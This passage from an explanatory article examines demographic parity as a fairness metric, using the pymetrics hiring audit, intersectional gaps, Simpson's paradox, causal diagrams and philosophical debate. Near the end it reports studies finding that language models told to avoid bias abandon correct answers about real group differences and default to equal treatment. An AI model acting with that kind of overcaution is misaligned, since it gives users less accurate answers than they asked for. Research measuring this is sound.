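| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all the applications Black applicants submitted. About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. The 26% figure that Stanford HAI reports is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI describes it as a share of applicants. The positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications, and 18.5% of Asian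 applicants applied to at least one.

If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group in each of these 82 positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. The gap averaged about 29 percentage points in these positions, compared with 6 points in the pooled data.

These positions also drew more applications from Black applicants, almost 490 on average, compared with fewer than 170 for the other positions analysed. This difference arises partly because gaps are easier to detect in large samples, so some positions with fewer applications may have had similar gaps that the test missed.

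Pooling by occupation hid much of the same pattern. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 17% of the positions analysed showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group where the average ratio for any race was below 0.8.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the main result. The researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate in that position, and their correction does not account for that choice, so some of the 82 findings could be false positives. But they found adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in only 6 of 748 positions with the same procedure, and the data included nearly as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants. If chance were the main cause, the two groups should have had similar results.

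### What the pymetrics study leaves open

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported it, so they expect their figures to understate total adverse impact. But the selection rates could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race had different results from those who did not.

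The study does not measure how qualified the applicants were or how well the games predicted job performance. It therefore cannot show whether any employer had a good justification for its model, or whether an equally useful model would have had a smaller gap. It also does not show whom employers hired, and it covers only one vendor, whose games may work very differently from résumé screening.

The researchers applied an American legal standard to data from many countries, and London was the most common city among applicants who gave a location. "Adverse impact" in this study therefore describes a statistical pattern, not a finding that an employer broke the law.

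The gaps arose even though pymetrics tried to prevent them. The company aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers whose work it funded found that all seven models they inspected were trained with limits on adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why the gaps appeared. One plausible reason is that a model can meet its limit on the training data but exceed it among actual applicants.

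### Combinations of race and sex

Equal overall rates can also hide gaps between *intersectional groups*, which are defined by a combination of protected attributes (Black women, for example). *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and a rule selects only Black men and white women.

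| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

The gaps disappear from the totals because women are selected less often than men among Black people and more often than men among white people. If sex changed the selection rate by the same number of percentage points in both races, parity for race and for sex would guarantee parity for all four combinations. Ferrara and colleagues cite Molina and Loiseau, who identify more general conditions under which checking each attribute separately is enough.

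Real gaps are rarely this extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found that standard machine learning methods can produce similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, describes later experiments in which models that met fairness requirements for single attributes often had substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

In the pymetrics data, the gaps mostly followed race. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of the positions analysed and against Black men in 9.7%, similar to the 10.6% for Black applicants as a whole. But the affected positions received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, compared with 26% for all Black applicants. Part of this increase arises because dividing the applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which lowers every other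 group's impact ratio.

### Checking many subgroups at once

An auditor could calculate a selection rate for every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 262,144. Kearns and colleagues instead limit the weighted gap described earlier:

weighted gap = group's share of the population × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate|.

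A rule passes if this figure is at most a chosen limit, γ, for every group in a stated collection. In the example above, the weighted gap for Black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. In a population of 1,000, the rule would have to select 125 more Black women to bring them up to the overall rate.

If the collection of groups included every possible set of people, any rule that selects some people and rejects others would fail, because its selection rate is 0% among those it rejects. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that an auditor can define fairly simply from protected attributes, such as "Black, female and over 60".

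To find the worst gap without checking every group, the auditor tries to predict the rule's decisions from protected attributes alone. Any group with a gap provides a way to do this. If the group's selection rate is below average, the auditor guesses that the rule rejects everyone in the group and selects everyone else. When the rule selects half of the population,

accuracy of the guess = 0.5 + 2 × weighted gap.

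In the example, guessing that the rule rejects only Black women is right 75% of the time, which is 0.5 plus twice the weighted gap of 0.125. A more accurate guess means a larger weighted gap, so an auditor can use ordinary prediction methods to search for badly treated groups.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, *weak agnostic learning*. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can solve it for every data set, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Methods such as regression often work well in practice, and the auditor can confirm any large gap they find by counting. But they may still miss a group that has a large gap, even when they find none.

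The same search can help to train a model. The method is a game like the one Agarwal and colleagues use, except that one player looks for the group with the largest violation instead of adjusting a penalty for each group on a short list. Kearns and colleagues tested a version that used false positive rates rather than selection rates, though their method also works for demographic parity. They used data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, and obtained models that were approximately fair across a very large collection of groups and still made useful predictions.

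### How much data the search needs

The sample size an auditor needs grows with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. For combinations of d yes-or-no attributes, the auditor needs a sample roughly proportional to d/ε² to estimate every weighted gap to within ε. Going from 9 attributes to 18 doubles the required sample, even though the number of full combinations rises from 512 to 262,144. Halving the allowed error quadruples the required sample.

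This is possible only because the weighting makes small groups count for little, so the method offers them almost no protection.

Other methods keep small groups, even though their rates are noisy. One adds imaginary people to each group before calculating its rate. Suppose a rule selects neither of the two people in a group. Adding one imaginary selection and one imaginary rejection gives a rate of 25%, while adding ten of each gives 45%. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that with many protected attributes, such a measure becomes uninformative because it depends mainly on how many imaginary people the analyst adds.

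*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* counts only statistically significant gaps, then averages the result over all subgroups. This keeps noise in tiny groups from dominating the measure, but it can miss a single badly treated group, especially a small one.

### Who chooses the unit of analysis

A selection rate depends on which decisions and people an auditor groups together. An auditor could analyze the pymetrics data for the vendor as a whole, or divide them by employer (156), model (555) or position (1,746). The vendor as a whole passed the four-fifths rule, but many positions failed it.

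American rules are inconsistent on this choice. The federal Guidelines call for comparisons within each job. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's guidance for Local Law 144 lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and the city's worked example appears to merge that data. An audit could therefore show a good impact ratio for Hispanic women overall and miss a bad one in a particular job. The researchers recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact separately for each position.

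That is a sensible default, because people who apply for the same position compete with one another and a single employer is responsible for the result. But narrow units also have drawbacks. The analysis of Black applicants left out 974 of the 1,746 positions. An employer could also exploit a strict per-position rule by splitting one job into many titles, each with too few applicants for a statistically significant result.

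An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing rates within each position and then adding up the shortfalls. In the earlier example where group a was behind in both jobs, matching group b's rates would have given group a another 15 selections in job 1 and 5 in job 2. The total shortfall is 20, even though the pooled rates are equal. The auditor should report each group's shortfalls separately, because otherwise they would cancel out in the example where each group was ahead in one job.

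Whoever chooses the unit of analysis should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, a vendor may pick the unit that gives it a passing result, and a critic who searches enough subgroups will eventually find a large gap by chance.

Statistics cannot determine how finely to divide people into groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that considering only single attributes has no adequate moral justification, but that it is unclear when to stop adding combinations. Sample size limits which groups an auditor can measure, but a group too small to test may still have a strong claim to attention if it has a history of exclusion.

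Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that group rates cannot identify which individual decisions were unfair. His method replaces a candidate's protected attributes and close proxies for them with values typical of the advantaged group, then checks whether the decision changes. Human reviewers can use the results to choose which rejections to examine, but the method misses the influence of any proxy the auditor has not listed.

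Checking one position at a time can also miss people whom every employer rejects. In the pymetrics data, about 4% of the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even if every position had satisfied demographic parity, the same people could have been rejected repeatedly.

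## Unequal rates that have other causes

Pooling decisions can hide gaps, but it can also create them. If women apply mostly to departments that reject most applicants, a university can admit a smaller share of women than men even though every department treats both sexes alike. Critics of demographic parity argue that such a gap is not unfair. Their objection has three premises:

1. A gap in selection rates is a correlation between decisions and group membership.
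2. This correlation can exist even if neither group membership nor bias influenced the decisions.
3. A gap is unfair only if group membership or bias influenced the decisions.

If all of these are true, some gaps are fair, and treating every gap as unfair misapplies the metric. A gap is a correlation, and many correlations have innocent causes. The main disagreement is whether a gap can be unfair even when the decision-maker did nothing wrong.

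### The Berkeley admissions study

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to two departments. The first admits 80% of its applicants and the second admits 20%. Eighty of the men and 20 of the women apply to the first department.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0 |
| Department 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0 |
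| Both departments | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 0.36 |

The overall impact ratio is 0.47, although neither department has a gap. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses within the parts.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But according to Fairlearn's summary of the study, only 4 of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and 6 showed a bias against men. Women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Testing 85 departments at the 5% level would produce about four significant gaps by chance, so some of these ten may not reflect bias.

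The study shows that application patterns can account for a large gap, but it doesn't show that the gap was fair. Bickel and his co-authors suggested that women's upbringing and education had steered them towards more crowded fields with worse job prospects.

### Differences in ability and need

Groups can also differ in something the decision-maker has good reason to consider. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give the example of predicting physical strength. If the predictions must satisfy parity between men and women, they may be too inaccurate to be useful.

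For instance, a rescue service may need people who can carry 60 kg. If 60% of the male applicants and 20% of the female applicants can do this, a perfect test produces a gap of 40 percentage points. The service can close the gap only by hiring people who cannot carry the load or rejecting people who can. Sex affects the result here through its effect on strength, but the service would hire any woman who passed. This defence fails if the job does not require carrying 60 kg, which is why courts ask whether a requirement is job-related.

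Groups can differ in their need for medical treatment. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) mentions genetic diseases that are more common in populations descended from a small number of founders. Suppose such a disease affects 10% of group a and 2% of group b, and the treatment has severe side effects. A doctor with a perfect test would treat 10% of group a and 2% of group b, an impact ratio of 0.2. Treating 6% of each group would satisfy parity, but it would leave four sick people untreated for every 100 members of group a and give four healthy people a harmful treatment for every 100 members of group b.

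### Conditional demographic parity

One response is to compare only people who are alike in some relevant way. Conditional demographic parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, D = d) for all groups a and b and every value d,

where D is a stated characteristic, such as the department. To check it, an auditor divides the applicants by department, calculates each group's selection rate within each department, and compares them. The two departments above satisfy conditional parity but violate ordinary demographic parity.

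*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) notes that conditional parity covers several other fairness criteria. For example, if the conditioning variable D is the label, conditional parity is the same as equalized odds.

An auditor can also calculate how much of an overall gap comes from gaps within departments and how much comes from where people apply:

- The part from within departments is the sum, over all departments, of the gap in the department × the average of the two groups' shares applying there.
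- The part from application patterns is the sum, over all departments, of the difference in the shares applying there × the average of the two groups' selection rates there.

In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, which is the whole gap. If department 1 had admitted only 12 of its 20 female applicants, women's overall admission rate would have been 28% and the gap 40 points, with 10 points coming from the gap within department 1 and 30 from application patterns.

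### How conditioning can hide discrimination

Conditional parity can excuse discrimination if the characteristic it conditions on is the source of the unfairness. Suppose a call centre hires only people with degrees, although a degree makes no difference to the work. In group a, 60% of applicants have a degree, compared with 30% in group b. The call centre hires half of the graduates from each group.

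| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates hired | 50% | 50% |
| Non-graduates hired | 0% | 0% |
| All applicants hired | 30% | 15% |

The firm satisfies conditional parity, even though its unnecessary requirement causes the entire gap. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* worked much the same way.

A characteristic can also keep affecting decisions after the original reason for using it has gone. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an automated system for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Human reviewers had rejected applications with poor spelling and grammar, which were more common among non-native speakers. The system, built from their decisions, learned to associate birthplace and address with rejection, and kept doing so after non-native applicants' English had improved. An auditor who compared only applicants with the same birthplace and address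 could have missed this effect.

Conditioning on many characteristics at once makes the problem worse. Seemingly neutral features can together reveal group membership, so an auditor who divides people by enough of them will find few categories that contain members of both groups. The auditor will then have almost nothing to compare, and the rule will pass by default.

Equal rates within a department can also hide discrimination when the groups' applicants differ in quality. Women who expect unfair treatment might apply only if they are very well qualified:

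| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 40 of 50 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Weaker applicants | 10 of 50 (20%) | None applied |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The department admits half the applicants of each sex, but a strong male applicant has a much better chance than a strong female one. The Berkeley comparison within departments could not rule out such a disparity, because it did not account for applicants' qualifications.

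*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the characteristic should be a "claim differentiator", something that gives people different moral claims to the benefit, such as need or merit. A degree that is no use in a call centre job does not strengthen anyone's claim to that job, so it should not excuse a gap in hiring rates.

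### Sorting causes with diagrams

A causal diagram shows how group membership might affect a decision, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A chain of arrows is a *path*. The analyst decides which paths are acceptable and then estimates the effect of the others.

| Path | Example | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → decision | A committee marks women down | Illegitimate |
| Sex → strength → decision | A rescue service selects people who can carry 60 kg | Legitimate if the job requires it |
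| Race → degree → decision | A call centre demands a degree it does not need | Illegitimate |
| Sex → department → decision | Women apply to more competitive departments | Disputed |

Demographic parity does not separate these paths, because an association through any of them can violate it.

To estimate the direct effect of sex on admissions, the analyst keeps each woman in the department she chose and estimates her chance of admission if the committee had treated her as a man. In the version of the example where department 1 admits 80% of men and 60% of women, equal treatment would raise women's overall admission rate from 28% to 32%. The direct effect is therefore 4 points, and the other 36 points of the gap come from the choice of department. The earlier method gave 10 points because it used the average share of both sexes applying to department 1, whereas only a fifth of women apply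 there.

This calculation assumes that men and women who apply to the same department are equally qualified. If they are not, the analyst must add qualifications to the diagram and compare similarly qualified men and women.

Makhlouf and colleagues consider causal criteria the most reliable for disparate treatment cases, where the question is whether the protected attribute influenced the decision. But people can agree on a causal diagram and still disagree about which paths are fair. One person may see the choice of department as free, while another sees it as the result of schools discouraging girls from studying mathematics. The university also shares some responsibility, since it helps decide how many places each department has.

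People may disagree about the diagram too. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) point out in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that observed data alone cannot show why groups differ. Treating race as a single cause also raises a philosophical problem. Race affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so it is unclear what should stay the same when an analyst imagines changing someone's race.

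### The case for unconditional parity

Defenders of demographic parity argue that explaining a gap does not always justify it. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have worse loan repayment records than men. One possible reason is that lenders allow men more time to pay, so the records make women look less reliable than they are. Another is that women are more likely to be single parents, which makes it harder to repay a loan. In that case the records are accurate but may reflect an unjust situation.

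Either explanation could justify lending to men and women at equal rates. Fairlearn says that using parity to measure fairness assumes one of the two, biased data or an unjust reality, and warns that the metric may not be meaningful if neither is true. Even if one is true, equal rates may not be the best remedy, because a loan that a single parent cannot repay may leave her worse off.

Parity can also be appropriate when everyone has an equal claim to what is on offer, whatever their label. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) traces the criterion to a group-based form of egalitarianism. It lists two standard objections, that parity ignores merit and that it reduces efficiency. In response to the second, it cites a review by Holzer and Neumark that found little evidence that affirmative action is inefficient. But affirmative action programmes rarely require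 equal selection rates, so the review is weak evidence about strict parity.

*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) suggests treating parity as an ideal that would arise naturally if opportunities did not depend on protected attributes. On this view, a gap is a reason to look for injustice, but forcing the rates to be equal does not remove the injustice. The ideal has exceptions, since even a perfectly just society could have more men than women who can carry 60 kg.

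### What the data are supposed to measure

Much of this dispute is about how far to trust the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes three "spaces". The *construct space* contains the qualities that ought to determine the decision, such as a student's perseverance. The *observed space* contains measurements of those qualities, such as survey answers. The *decision space* contains the outcomes.

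They call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. Since nobody can observe the construct space directly, a decision-maker has to make an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two "worldviews":

- "What you see is what you get" assumes that the measurements are nearly accurate.
- "We're all equal" assumes that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, so any large difference in the measurements is an error.

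Suppose a survey finds that 50% of group a and 30% of group b have enough perseverance for college. Under the first worldview, a college should admit people according to their survey results, even if admission rates are then unequal. Under the second, the survey has underestimated group b, and equal admission rates would prevent that error from reducing group b's share of the places.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this model for defining bias and non-discrimination in terms of an unknowable construct space. Yeom and Tschantz, who use the same model, accept that it often cannot provide a practical test. They argue that its value is in showing which assumptions support which fairness criteria.

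They do this with a concept called *disparity amplification*. For a yes-or-no decision, a model amplifies disparity if

gap in selection rates > gap in true qualification rates.

A model that satisfies demographic parity never amplifies a disparity, because its gap in selection rates is zero. If the groups are equally qualified, parity is also the only way to avoid amplification, and a perfect model satisfies it. If they are not, parity limits accuracy as Zhao and Gordon's bound describes, with true qualifications in place of recorded labels. For the rescue service, where 60% of men and 20% of women can carry the load, the average of the two groups' accuracy rates is at most 80% under parity.

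Equalized odds has the opposite weakness. If the labels are accurate, it prevents amplification and allows a perfect model. But suppose half of each group is qualified, and biased managers have recorded only 30% of group b as qualified. A model that reproduces their records exactly satisfies equalized odds, yet it selects 50% of group a and 30% of group b, a gap of 20 points when the true gap is zero.

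Most real data probably fall between the two worldviews, as Yeom and Tschantz recognise. They propose a range of intermediate worldviews that differ in how biased the data are. If the labels show a gap of 20 points and an analyst attributes half of it to biased records, a gap of up to 10 points in selection rates would not amplify disparity. However, it is difficult to find evidence for how much of the gap comes from biased records.

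Yeom and Tschantz do not claim that avoiding amplification is enough for fairness, since a model that avoids it can still make more mistakes about one group. Avoiding it may not always be necessary either, because a policy meant to correct past wrongs could reasonably favour the group that suffered them. Yeom and Tschantz recommend investigating violations, and warn that automatically equalising the rates would treat the symptom rather than the cause.

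### When injustice justifies parity

Friedler and colleagues' model covers measurement errors but does not separate people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed. Hertweck and colleagues add this distinction and use "life's bias" to mean everything that leads people with the same potential to develop different abilities, such as differences in school quality.

Not all of these influences are unjust. Some differences result from people's own choices, and philosophers disagree about whether others are unjust, such as those that arise because only some parents read to their children. Hertweck and her co-authors use two counterexamples with no measurement error to reject a seemingly plausible rule that takes this into account. The rule is to use demographic parity if, and only if, the groups have equal innate potential and the gap comes from biased measurement or unjust life's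 bias.

In the first example, a severe disease is equally likely in all groups at conception, but pollution during pregnancy increases the risk. Discrimination has forced many members of one group to live near chemical factories, so their children have the disease more often. A treatment before birth prevents the disease but causes regular migraines. A perfect test would lead doctors to treat more people from the group exposed to pollution.

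The difference in need is unjust, so the rule requires parity. But the treatment helps every sick child and harms every healthy one, so equalising the rates would harm at least one child and help none. This is a stronger argument than a loss of total welfare, because no individual has a reason to prefer parity.

In the second counterexample, a flood has hit a region where rescue drones save more people per trip in a crowded city than in the suburbs, and most members of one group live in the city. Sending the drones wherever they save the most lives would give that group a much better chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so parity matters even if no injustice caused the groups to live in different places.

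Hertweck and colleagues admit that this case is less clear, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people are in danger in each area and 100 drones are available. Each drone can save ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending them all to the city saves 1,000 people. Equal rescue rates would require sending about 91 drones to the suburbs, and would save only about 91 people in each area. Hertweck and colleagues favour a compromise between saving lives and equal chances, so the example supports giving parity some weight but not enforcing it fully.

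Weerts and her co-authors distinguish the two cases by who benefits from a favourable decision. Equal rates of rescue give the groups an equal benefit because everyone benefits from being rescued, but equal rates of treatment do not, because only people who are ill benefit from it. By this standard, parity is easier to justify for job interviews than for loans, which can harm people who default. This assumes that every candidate is qualified enough to benefit from an interview.

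Even a decision that benefits everyone may benefit one group more. An interview, for example, usually matters more to someone who is unemployed. Weerts and colleagues also doubt that equalising interview rates can do much to correct unequal education, especially if later stages of hiring remain unfair.

### Whether fairness requires parity

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a prediction can be perfectly fair and still violate demographic parity, even when base rates are equal. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin marked above 0.5.

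| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The algorithm uses the right information and ignores the rooms, so it cannot be unfair to anyone because of their room. But its rate of positive predictions differs by 10 points between the rooms. Hedden concludes that parity is not necessary for fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, the example rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary conditions.

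Hedden's argument is convincing for the kind of unfairness he has in mind, treating individuals unfairly because of their group. It is weaker against someone who cares about how benefits are distributed between groups, or who thinks accurate predictions can perpetuate an injustice. Hedden would attribute that unfairness to society or to the decisions people base on the predictions, not to the algorithm.

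The random assignment also limits what the example shows about persistent gaps. With thousands of people, the two rooms would almost certainly have a similar mix of coins and similar rates of positive predictions. Unlike room assignment, race and sex influence people's characteristics and have been the basis of oppression, as Hedden acknowledges. He accepts that a gap can be some evidence of unfairness, although how strong that evidence is depends on what else is known about the population.

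Räz (2021) defends parity in *Group Fairness: Independence Revisited*. He re-examines the objections of Dwork, Hardt and their respective co-authors, finds the case against parity rather weak, and argues that parity has a distinctive role among fairness criteria. His position is compatible with Hedden's main conclusion, because equal selection rates can matter morally in some decisions without being necessary for fairness in all of them.

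### Whether language models recognise relevant differences

Language models can also wrongly treat every difference between groups as unfair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. One question was about a shop that bans head coverings. American law generally requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so the shop may be able to refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab.

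They used two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of correct answers among questions that call for a distinction. *Contextual awareness* checks whether a model draws distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where groups should be treated alike).

Random guessing would score about 0.33 on both. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness, and sometimes led a model to abandon a correct answer, for example that women were overrepresented in an occupation.

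Some of the questions have factual answers, but others depend on contested values, such as which groups should benefit from affirmative action. A low score on those may reflect disagreement with the researchers rather than a failure to notice a difference. The tests also measure answers to questions, not selection rates, so they do not show how a model would choose between real applicants.

In later work, *DART* (2026) used additional training to raise one small model's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also found that gains in accuracy could make the model's explanations more harmful unless the training corrected for that harm.

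Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models are often capable of difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets of questions about values. Their method, which asks a model to decide whether a distinction is appropriate before answering, produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

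This does not mean that the models had learned when to draw distinctions. Half of the questions called for equal treatment, yet in the first step several models answered almost every time that a distinction was appropriate. Doing so can raise a model's difference awareness score, which does not penalise unnecessary distinctions. On two of the four question sets, giving the models the correct answer to the first step hardly changed their final answers.

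### Questions to answer before using the metric

The metric is easier to interpret if an organisation answers these questions before calculating it:

1. Who benefits from being selected? If selection helps only some people, as with medical treatment, equal rates may harm members of both groups.
2. What gives someone a claim to the benefit? If everyone has an equal claim, the overall rates are the right comparison. If claims depend on need or merit, the organisation should compare people with similar needs or merits.
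3. How reliable are the labels? If they reflect biased judgements, equalized odds can preserve the bias. If they are accurate, the organisation should ask whether the differences they record are themselves unjust.
4. What could explain a gap? A causal diagram can help to list the possibilities, including differences that existed before people applied.
5. Would the explanation justify the gap? An organisation should be able to defend a requirement on grounds other than its ability to make the gap disappear.
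6. Is equality the right goal? If a firm interviews 40% of one group and 30% of another, cutting the higher rate to 30% achieves parity without helping anyone. Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*. Baumann and colleagues describe alternatives, such as giving the worst-off group the best outcome possible or ensuring that every group reaches a minimum.
7. What will happen if there is a gap? The organisation could investigate the cause, change a requirement, recruit more widely or equalise the rates. Hedden points out that the best response may lie outside the algorithm, for example in changes to the tax or criminal justice systems.
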